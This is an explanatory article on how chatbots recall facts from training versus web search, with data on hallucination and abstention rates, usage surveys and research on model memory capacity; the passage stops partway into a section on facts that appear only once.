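# Asking chatbots for facts: how reliable is their recall of web data, especially of numbers and time series?

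## What happens when a chatbot answers a factual question from memory?

A chatbot is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and writes a reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Each contains a model, a trained neural network that produces the text. The company adds other parts around the model, and the important one for factual questions is web search. When someone asks for a population, a share price or an inflation rate, the chatbot can look the figure up, which is called retrieval, or the model can produce it from what it retained in training, which is called recall.

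### How training leaves facts in a model

Developers train a model on very large amounts of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. For example, "generates" may become "generat" and "es". According to the specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words, so the average word takes nearly two tokens.

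Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a token and the bar means "given the text so far". The training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the text runs "In the year to June 2023, U.S. consumer prices rose 3.0 percent", and treat "3.0" as a single token for simplicity. If the model gave "3.0" a probability of 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. If later training lifts that to 50%, the penalty falls to about 0.7.

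To lower the penalty, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, of which a large model has many billions. Each adjustment changes a great many parameters slightly, and the model uses the same parameters to produce every other sentence. As a result, the model holds no copy of the pages that anyone could consult, and no parameter contains "June 2023: 3.0%". A model can sometimes reproduce a much-repeated passage word for word, but it does so by generating the passage again, with no original to check it against. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network is less reliable for the titles of publications than a database filled from the same training data.

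The training text also has no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. This stage of training rewards likely text, so it favors correct figures only to the extent that people write them down more often than incorrect ones. Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing it with more questions. This later training can also teach the model to admit when it doesn't know the answer.

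### One question, two paths

A user might ask a chatbot, "What was U.S. headline inflation in June 2023?" Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, including food and energy. The official answer is 3.0%, the rise in prices over 12 months before seasonal adjustment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2023), released on July 12, 2023. The release opens with a different figure, 0.2%, which is the rise in June alone after seasonal adjustment.

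When a chatbot answers from memory, the model receives the question as tokens and computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. The chatbot's software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The digits of "3.0%" are produced the same way as the words before them. If the training data contained plenty of writing about that month, the model will probably assign most of the probability to "3.0". If it contained little, the model still computes a probability for every token, and tokens that look like an inflation rate will still lead, because a number nearly always follows the words "inflation was". No step in the procedure stops it when a fact is missing. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, which often helps, but without a search tool that reasoning also comes from the model's parameters.

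On the retrieval path, the model first generates a search query. The chatbot's software runs the search, fetches a page such as the Bureau's release, and adds its text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then generates a reply token by token, as before, but its input now contains "3.0 percent", so the task is closer to copying.

A chatbot can also make mistakes when it copies from a text it has been given. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), like several other works, distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the text or instructions that the model received. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a faithfulness error. A model was given a page about Gerard III, Count of Guelders, and asked about the wife of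 Gerard I. It answered with the wife of Gerard III. With a table of monthly inflation, the same mistake would be to give May's figure when asked for June's.

Developers measure a chatbot's search and recall abilities separately, and the two improve at different rates. Google DeepMind (2025) found that the error rate of its Gemini 3 Pro model was 55% lower than that of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that test search, and 35% lower on questions that test recall.

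The person asking may not be able to tell whether the chatbot recalled its answer or searched for it. Either way, the reply can be "U.S. headline inflation was 3.0% in June 2023." Whether a chatbot searches depends on the product, its settings and the question. A retrieved answer often comes with a link, which is worth opening. But a recalled answer can also cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because writers on inflation cite it constantly, and an incorrect "3.4%" recalled from memory would read just as smoothly. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) lists plausible citations among the things users fail to catch.

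### Why the same question can get different answers

The software that picks each token usually draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so it does not always take the most probable one. This is called sampling. Suppose a model gives the official figure, "3.0%", a probability of 70%, "3.1%" 15%, "4.0%" 10%, and everything else 5%. Of ten people who ask, about seven will get the official figure and three will get something else, and each will see only their own reply.

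A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At one, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at zero, it should always take the most probable token. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that numerical answers varied almost as much at zero as at one. The researchers repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that they ran without web search, for U.S. economic growth in each quarter since the 1940s. The standard deviation of its answers for the same quarter was 0.79 percentage points at temperature one and 0.76 at zero. The wording varied less at zero, where 42% of pairs of replies shared their first 50 characters, compared with 22% at one. The researchers attributed the remaining variation to other sources of randomness in large models, and they averaged several replies to each query, whereas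 an ordinary user gets only one.

Asking the same question again is an easy but limited check. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Differing answers are a good reason to distrust all of them, but matching answers are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that tends strongly towards a wrong figure will give that figure each time.

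### Where the training data stops

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. In practice, the cutoff is not sharp. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most complete, which can be well before the training data ends. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

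A model can recall a statistic only if the statistic was published before the model's training data ended. The Bureau released the June 2023 inflation figure on July 12, so a model whose data ended on June 30, 2023 could not have learned it, even if the model retained a good deal about June.

Models differ in how they answer questions about periods after their training cutoff. In an example that Wang and colleagues collected, someone asked ChatGPT when Russia attacked Kyiv, and it replied that no attack had taken place as of its last update in September 2021. That was out of date by 2023, but the user could tell from the reply that it might be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, gave Crane and colleagues economic figures for every quarter they asked about, up to 2027, and treated the later ones as forecasts. Their instructions required an answer every time, so this is weak evidence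 about what the model would do without that requirement.

The same experiment suggests that recall weakens even before the cutoff. For most of the four economic series tested, the typical error roughly doubled in the run-up to April 2024. The samples are small, but there is a plausible explanation. News reports mention a statistic on the day of its release, while books and academic papers about the same quarter appear months or years later, too late to be in the training data of a model with an early cutoff.

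### Figures that belong to a date

Inflation is a time series, one quantity that someone measures repeatedly over time. The July 2023 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2023) gives the 12-month rate for each month, and a few of its values show how far the answer moves while the question barely changes:

| Month | U.S. headline inflation over 12 months |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | 9.1% |
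| December 2022 | 6.5% |
| May 2023 | 4.0% |
| June 2023 | 3.0% |
| July 2023 | 3.2% |

A question about a time series has to specify the period as well as the quantity and the place. For example, "U.S. inflation is 4.0%" was correct in mid-June 2023 but outdated a month later.

Some series have a further complication, which is that the figure for a single period can change. The June 2023 inflation rate did not: it was still 3.0% in the Bureau's table a month later. Economic growth is less settled. Statistical agencies publish a first release soon after a quarter ends, then revise it as more data come in, as they re-estimate seasonal patterns, and as they change their methods. Here is an invented example, for one quarter:

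| When the agency publishes | Growth in that quarter |
|---|---|
| One month after the quarter ends (first release) | 2.0% |
| Two months later | 2.3% |
| Five years later (revised value) | 2.9% |

A newspaper from the week of the first release would report 2.0%, and a history of the period might report 2.9%. Neither is a mistake, because the first release is what people had to act on at the time and the revised value is a better estimate of what happened in the economy. Both kinds of text end up in the training data, often without a clear date. A model that blended the two and answered "2.5%" would be giving a figure the agency never published. Crane and colleagues found evidence of this kind of blending in the growth figures that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them.

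### Right, wrong or abstained

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was a term that sounds statistical, Claude's was an investment fund described as trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context. The models generated them the same way they generate correct answers, by producing likely-looking tokens.

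The alternative was abstention, a reply along the lines of "I don't know". A question of fact thus has three possible outcomes: the answer is right, it is wrong, or the model abstains. A test that reports only the share of right answers hides the difference between the last two, and the difference can be very large. OpenAI published a full breakdown for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For newer models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers questions from business, law, health and other fields, which models answer without web search. Its published scores are enough to work out the three shares:

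| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI), SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI), SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The AA-Omniscience rows count partial answers as abstentions, and the last row adds up to slightly over 100% because of rounding. The two tests use different questions, so only rows from the same test can be compared. On SimpleQA, the two models get almost the same number of answers right, but one gets nearly three times as many wrong as the other. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gets more answers right than Gemini 4 Carbon but about four times as many wrong. Someone who will check every answer might prefer Claude, while someone who will check none should prefer Gemini.

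"Hallucination rate" has at least two meanings. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis uses it for wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. For the same set of replies from Claude Fable 5.1, the first method gives 22% and the second gives about 69%.

Numbers are usually harder to mark than names because a wrong number can be nearly right. If a chatbot puts June 2023 inflation at 3.1%, a strict marker counts the answer as wrong. The error matters to a landlord who raises rent in line with the index, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether inflation had come down from its 2022 peak. Some researchers therefore set a tolerance, while others, including Crane and colleagues, measure how far off the answers are. A model's share of right answers on figures means little unless the reader knows how close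 an answer had to be to count as right.

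## Why do people ask chatbots for facts they could look up?

The U.S. inflation rate for June 2023 is available free on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website, but many people now ask a chatbot instead.

### How common the habit is

The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center, a polling organization that surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day. In 2024, Pew instead asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% said yes. That figure includes people who tried one once and gave up, so use probably grew somewhat more than the two numbers suggest.

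Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots. Pew found that 42% of all adults use them for it, compared with 25% for fun or entertainment and 13% for news. Half of adults never use a chatbot, and among those who do, the share who search for information is 86%. Some press reports confused the two shares. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News article (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), gave 42% as the share of chatbot users, about half the correct figure.

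Younger adults do all this much more than older ones. The daily figures below are from Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), and the rest are from the main report on the same survey:

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Search for information with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | about half |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | about half |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 37% |
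| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 20% |

"Searching for information" can mean anything from planning a holiday to checking a date. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) includes a narrower measure, the use of AI to answer factual questions. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States for the report. In the summer of 2025, 11% had used AI to answer factual questions in the past week, up from 6% a year earlier. Since 34% had used a generative AI tool that week, about a third of weekly users were asking it for facts.

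News is a smaller use, and it is growing unevenly. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication, noted no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news.

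Elections show a similar pattern. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 U.S. adults in late September 2026, before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 12% to get information on how to vote.

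### What the usage records add

People may misreport their own habits, so records of what they type are useful. The largest published analysis covers 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard used software to sort the messages by topic and purpose, without reading them. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "asking" (the user wants information or advice), 40% were "doing" (such as drafting a text) and 11% were "expressing". Asking had reached 52% by July 2025, according to forklightning, a blog by one of the researchers.

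The study also sorted conversations by topic, which separates requests for facts from requests for advice. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that information-seeking made up 24% of conversations, up from 14% a year earlier. In the same data, requests for specific information were the largest of 23 detailed categories, at 18.3%, according to *How2Everything* (2026), a paper on how-to instructions. Users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. If messages divide among these categories as conversations do, more than 450 million a day were requests for specific information.

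OpenAI has since reported a surge in requests for images and other media. Its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, which includes data from 2026, still lists information-seeking as one of the three leading uses, along with practical guidance and writing.

The share of requests that seek information varies widely across other collections of conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), it is 34% for ChatGPT, 43% for Grok and 63% for Perplexity, a chatbot designed around web search. *WildSEEK* (2026) classified more than 1.8 million prompts from several datasets and found that information-seeking was the largest category in all but one, with shares from 42% to 74%. The datasets differ in their users and purposes, and some come from public test sites whose visitors are unlike ordinary ChatGPT users, so OpenAI's lower figure is the better guide to everyday use. Requests for information are also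 common at work. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, they and requests to improve existing text together made up almost 60% of prompts.

It is harder to tell how many of these requests are for a number. In the *WildSEEK* sample, 7.4% of information-seeking queries were about economics and finance. That category would include questions about inflation rates and share prices, but also requests for advice about money. Even a small share of several hundred million daily requests would be a large number of requests for figures.

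### What people gain by asking

A chatbot answers the inflation question with one number in one sentence. A traditional search engine returns a list of links, and the user has to open one and look for the figure. The Bureau's release opens with the monthly change, not the 12-month rate, so a hurried reader can come away with the wrong figure.

People who use chatbots for news often mention convenience. When the Reuters Institute asked for their reasons, 39% said that a chatbot is faster than other ways of getting news, and 35% liked feeling that they could get an answer to any question. For 24%, a chatbot is the first place they go for most things, which suggests that some people use one out of habit. The survey recorded users' impressions of speed rather than measured times, and it covered only news. Still, there is no obvious reason why someone who finds a chatbot faster for news would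 find it slower for a population figure.

Simon and colleagues got similar replies when they asked people why they trusted AI answers on search pages. One respondent wrote that such an answer saves time and is "usually close to what I'm looking for". The researchers connect this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Satisficing works well when a rough answer is enough, and whether a rough figure is enough depends on its purpose.

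Looking up a figure also requires knowing what the statistic is called, who publishes it and which of several versions is relevant. A person who has never heard of the Consumer Price Index can still ask a chatbot how much prices went up in the year to summer 2023. This help probably matters to many people. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 U.S. adults in July and August, only about half said it was easy to find factual information on subjects that interest them.

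People also use chatbots because they can ask follow-up questions. Someone who has just read "3.0%" may want to know why inflation had fallen so far since the previous summer, or what it was in Canada. With a search engine, each question requires a new search. In a chat, the user can type "And in Canada?", because the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one. Follow-up questions were the most common use of chatbots for news in 33 of the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about uses, and 42% of users reported asking them. The most common motive, also at 42%, was wanting more depth or explanation. For someone who wants to understand a figure, this is an advantage over a table of statistics. But one question can lead to five or six further claims, each of which the model may have recalled from training.

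A chatbot's fluent, confident wording probably also encourages people to ask it for facts, though the evidence for this is weaker. It is not among the motives the Reuters Institute reports, but people may not notice its effect on them. Simon and colleagues suggest that getting a concise summary almost instantly was enough for many respondents to give the answer some provisional trust. Human experts tend to hesitate when they are unsure, so a reader used to them could easily take a chatbot's lack of hesitation as a sign of accuracy, even though its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

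Distrust of official sources may drive some people to chatbots, but convenience explains the overall pattern better. AP-NORC found that only 18% of Americans trust the federal government's information on inflation and the cost of living a great deal or quite a bit, down from 26% in 2024, even though it is the topic they follow most closely. But they trust chatbots even less. For information on the government, 11% had a high level of trust in federal agencies and 7% in AI chatbots, the lowest of the 15 sources listed. And 62% had used a federal website to look something up.

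### AI answers inside search engines

Many people get AI answers without choosing to ask a chatbot. Search engines such as Google now place an AI-written summary above the links for many queries, so a person looking something up may read a model's answer first. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, more than the 49% who use chatbots.

Data from other countries suggests that availability matters more than preference. Across the six countries that Simon and colleagues studied in 2025, 54% of people had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week. The share was 70% in Argentina, 64% in the United Kingdom and 61% in the United States, but only 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced its AI summaries.

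These summaries also make the survey figures harder to interpret. Florida Politics' *How U.S. adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* reports that 60% of Americans surveyed in 2025 said they used AI to find information at least some of the time. Pew's figure for the following year is lower, at 42%, likely in part because Pew asked only about chatbots. More recently, AP-NORC asked adults where they go first to check whether election news is true, and 37% named an internet search while only 4% named a chatbot. Some of those searches, though, will have begun with a summary written by a model.

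### Do people believe the answers?

Surveys of trust in AI answers give results from 7% to 50%. Much of the difference comes from who answered and how high the question set the bar:

| What people were judging | Who answered | Share expressing trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the government from a chatbot | U.S. adults, 2026 | 7% ("a great deal" or "quite a bit") | AP-NORC |
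| Whether information from AI is reliable and factual | U.S. adults, 2026 | 9% ("extremely" or "very" confident) | AP-NORC |
| News from chatbots | All respondents, 2026 | 20% | Reuters Institute |
| News from chatbots | Chatbot users, 2026 | 44% | Reuters Institute |
| AI answers on search pages | People in six countries who had seen one in the past week, 2025 | 50% | Simon and colleagues |

The first two rows count only people with strong trust. In the second, 49% had little or no confidence, which leaves about 42% somewhere in between. The last three rows come from surveys of several countries, so the table does not show a trend over time.

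The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Distrust keeps some people away. In the Pew survey, 45% of those who don't use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, although 60% said they were not interested. Using chatbots may also build trust, and not always for good reasons. Suppose someone asks for 20 figures, the chatbot gets four of them wrong, and the person checks two at random. They will probably find no errors, so the chatbot will seem close to perfect. People can tell that a restaurant recommendation was bad when they eat there, but a wrong revenue figure usually looks no different from a right one.

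Only 20% of U.S. adults told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People who regularly use chatbots for a particular purpose may feel more able to judge accuracy. Guskin and Schreier describe a 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF in which 29% of Americans used AI for health information at least monthly, and 56% of these users were confident that they could tell what was true from what was false.

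There is less evidence on where people think the answers come from. Some respondents told Simon and colleagues that AI "knows" more because it draws on huge amounts of data, including textbooks, websites and scientific literature. One explained that "AI models are trained on vast amounts of information" and so have a general grasp of many topics. That describes training accurately, but the question was about answers on search pages, which sometimes link to web pages as their sources. The respondent was using what models learn in training to explain trust in answers that may have been retrieved from the web.

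Some people are unsure whether they have seen an AI answer. In the same survey, 19% did not know whether any of their searches in the past week had produced one, and 10% of Americans told Pew they were not sure whether they ever read AI summaries. Someone who can't tell whether a model wrote the text is unlikely to know whether that model searched the web first. This matters a lot for a figure like last month's inflation rate, which the model could only have found by searching.

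### When asking makes sense

Asking a chatbot is still reasonable for well-known facts, such as the year a war ended or the approximate population of France, because it will usually give the right answer in a few seconds. Even on the Artificial Analysis test, Claude Fable 5.1 was right about two-thirds of the time from memory, and widely repeated facts should be easier. In the Pew survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said that they hurt. People who have absorbed a few wrong figures may not know it, but these opinions are still evidence that chatbots are useful.

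Some users also reduce the risk by treating the AI answer as a starting point. Several respondents in the 2025 survey said they read it and then compared it with another source, especially on health or politics. This can work well for statistics, where the chatbot names the index and the agency that publishes it, and the user then gets the number from the agency.

A simple calculation shows when it is reasonable to skip that second step. Let *t* be the time saved by not looking the figure up, *d* the extra probability of a wrong answer compared with using the official page, and *c* the cost of a wrong answer, measured in time. Asking the chatbot is the better choice when

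d × c < t

Suppose that asking a chatbot saves two minutes. If the chatbot is wrong two percentage points more often than the official page, asking still saves time on average as long as a mistake would waste less than 100 minutes. This is true of most questions asked out of idle curiosity. If the chatbot is wrong 25 percentage points more often, the limit falls to eight minutes, which is less time than it would take to correct a wrong number in a report that colleagues have already read.

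Users know roughly how much time they save by asking a chatbot, and they can often guess how much harm a mistake would do. They have much more trouble judging how much likelier a mistake is than if they looked the fact up. The difference varies with the kind of fact, and someone who has had years of good answers about famous events may assume the same accuracy for a small company's 2019 revenue.

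## Why would training on the web be expected to give accurate recall, and where does that reasoning fail?

People who trust a chatbot's figures often reason that the figure is on the web, the model trained on the web, and so the model must have the figure. Spelled out, that argument has five steps:

1. The fact is on the web.
2. The training data included a page with the fact.
3. Training stored the fact in the model's parameters.
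4. The question brings the fact out.
5. The model states it faithfully.

Each step is plausible, and for famous facts all five usually hold. But the conclusion depends on all of them. If each step held for 95% of facts, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 77%. When a step fails, a model can still guess the right figure, but it isn't recalling the fact.

### Language models as knowledge bases

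In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) made an early case for getting facts from language models. A knowledge base is a database of facts in a fixed form, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Building one from text requires software that finds names, works out what each name refers to and extracts the relations between them, and mistakes at each stage add up. Petroni and colleagues suggested having a language model complete sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" instead. Developers wouldn't have to label data by hand or decide in advance which relations to store, and extending the model to more facts would only take more text.

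The best model tested, Google's BERT-large, had 340 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. It ranked the right word first, out of about 21,000, for 74.5% of one-to-one facts, such as countries and their capitals, but for only 16.1% of birthplaces and 1.4% of birth dates. Always answering with the most common date in the test would have been right 1.9% of the time. Some of the model's right answers may also have been guesses, because it did better when the answer was a common word in its training text. When asked for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Conti, it rated Florence, the right answer, about as likely as Rome.

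Even so, BERT-large roughly matched a conventional extraction system, although the researchers had given that system the sentences containing the facts. They concluded that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases".

Much of that prediction has held for later models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o gave made-up names for the contest's challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

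Training also gives some reason to expect accurate recall, because it favors the figure people write most often. When a fact is repeated many times, correct copies should outnumber the occasional typing error.

### Getting into the training data

Some figures never appear on an ordinary web page. A website may keep old share prices in a database and show a price only when a visitor picks a date, so software that collects pages for training may miss it.

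Developers also discard much of what they collect. They commonly use a classifier to score each page for quality and drop pages below a threshold, which can easily exclude an obscure page with a rare fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched the rejected pages of a public web collection for hard questions. The three strongest models they tested still gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong ones, on about 98% of the questions.

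That is encouraging, but the researchers kept only questions whose answers they could confirm in independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, so each fact appeared in at least one other place. If a figure appears only on one low-scoring page, removing that page removes the figure from the training data. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether the page was kept.

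### Is the model big enough?

Perhaps a model simply has no room for so many figures. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Take 5,000 shares over 20 years, with 252 trading days in a year:

5,000 × 252 × 20 = 25.2 million closing prices

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values, about enough for three significant digits, so storing the prices at that precision takes 252 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that their models retained about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. At that rate, 126 million parameters would hold every price. Prices to the cent might take 17 bits each, which would raise the total to 214 million parameters. The largest open model in Bojie Li's comparison has 1.6 trillion parameters.

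But the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from favorable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models, with at most half a billion parameters, only on biographies of invented people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

They then added junk. Seven-eighths of the training text now described a huge number of other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures, this cut the capacity for the useful facts by up to a factor of 20. Applied to the share prices, these rates give:

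| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for the prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 126 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 252 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | about 5 billion |

The loss in the last row shrank to a factor of 2 when the researchers put a special marker before the useful text, much as a trusted website's name might mark a real page. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm.

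Other methods of measuring capacity give different numbers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 for random labels. At these rates, storing the share prices would take between 70 million and 320 million parameters.

A more serious objection is that a real model needs its parameters for other things. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up some of the space. But even if only a thousandth of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model's capacity, at 2 bits per parameter, were free for share prices, that would be 3.2 billion bits, nearly 13 times what the prices require. Size alone is therefore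 a poor explanation if a model that large fails to recall a closing price from 2011.

### Repetition is scarcer than space

Most of those prices are rarely repeated. Showing a model each one 1,000 times would take 25.2 billion statements of a price, or about 500 billion tokens of training text at 20 tokens per statement. The web has many sentences about share prices on the day of a crash, but a medium-sized company's closing price on an ordinary day probably appears only in a few tables.

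*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which models memorized almost nothing accurately when they went through the facts fewer than about 35 times, and the gains leveled off only at around 1,000 passes. Real training runs make far fewer passes over most of their data, but a single pass can include the same fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large web crawl might present the capital of the United States a million times. However, the web repeats some facts much more often than others.

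The experiments don't establish a universal minimum number of exposures, because researchers ran them on small models and artificial lists of facts, and larger models may need fewer repetitions. Estimates of total capacity also differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Bojie Li cites an estimate that learning the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes.

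### How size and frequency combine

Published models provide a more realistic test. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with only 32 works. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, publication and identifier with scholarly databases, and lowered the score if a detail was contradicted. A separate model judged whether the reference fitted the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

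For 16 models whose sizes are public, quality followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Putting three model sizes into the formula gives these predictions:

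| Model size | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, each further gain requires multiplying the model's size or the number of works on the topic. Making the model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,650 times as many works.

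At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate references. Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which the service could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another small model listed an author named Smith on all 24 topics.

Higher up the scale, quality improves steadily as models get larger, and many errors are partial. A model may cite a real paper with the wrong year or co-author. The service fully verified 30% of references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 63% from a 70-billion-parameter one and 72% from a 405-billion-parameter one.

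The curve flattens towards a ceiling for the largest models. The largest closed models scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85 overall, with 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters.

The researchers explain the curve with an idea called superposition. A network has to represent more facts than it has independent directions, so the representations overlap and interfere. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger networks have less interference. The network recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the noise from this interference. The data fit this account, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

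Model size and topic frequency together account for about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599), and size alone accounts for 42%. Training matters too, since models of equal size differed by as much as 0.23. The researchers could not fit the whole formula to all 38 models because some are closed and their size is unknown, but quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38.

The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while the median was 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model was better at recalling the long tail, the many facts that each appear in few documents.

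It is uncertain how far this finding applies to inflation rates and revenues. The study didn't test numerical quantities, and it let each model choose which ten papers to list, whereas a user who asks for a company's 2019 revenue wants one specific figure. The finding is also a correlation, and it uses the number of papers as a proxy for the number of training examples.

Bojie Li found a similar relationship between size and recall with a different set of facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to test a wide range of models. Among 93 open models, the share of right answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning, so a new, cheap model's skill at solving problems is not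 a sign that its memory for facts has improved as much.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would remain even if a model stored everything it read. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved a lower bound on the error rate after the first stage of training, before developers turn the model into an assistant.

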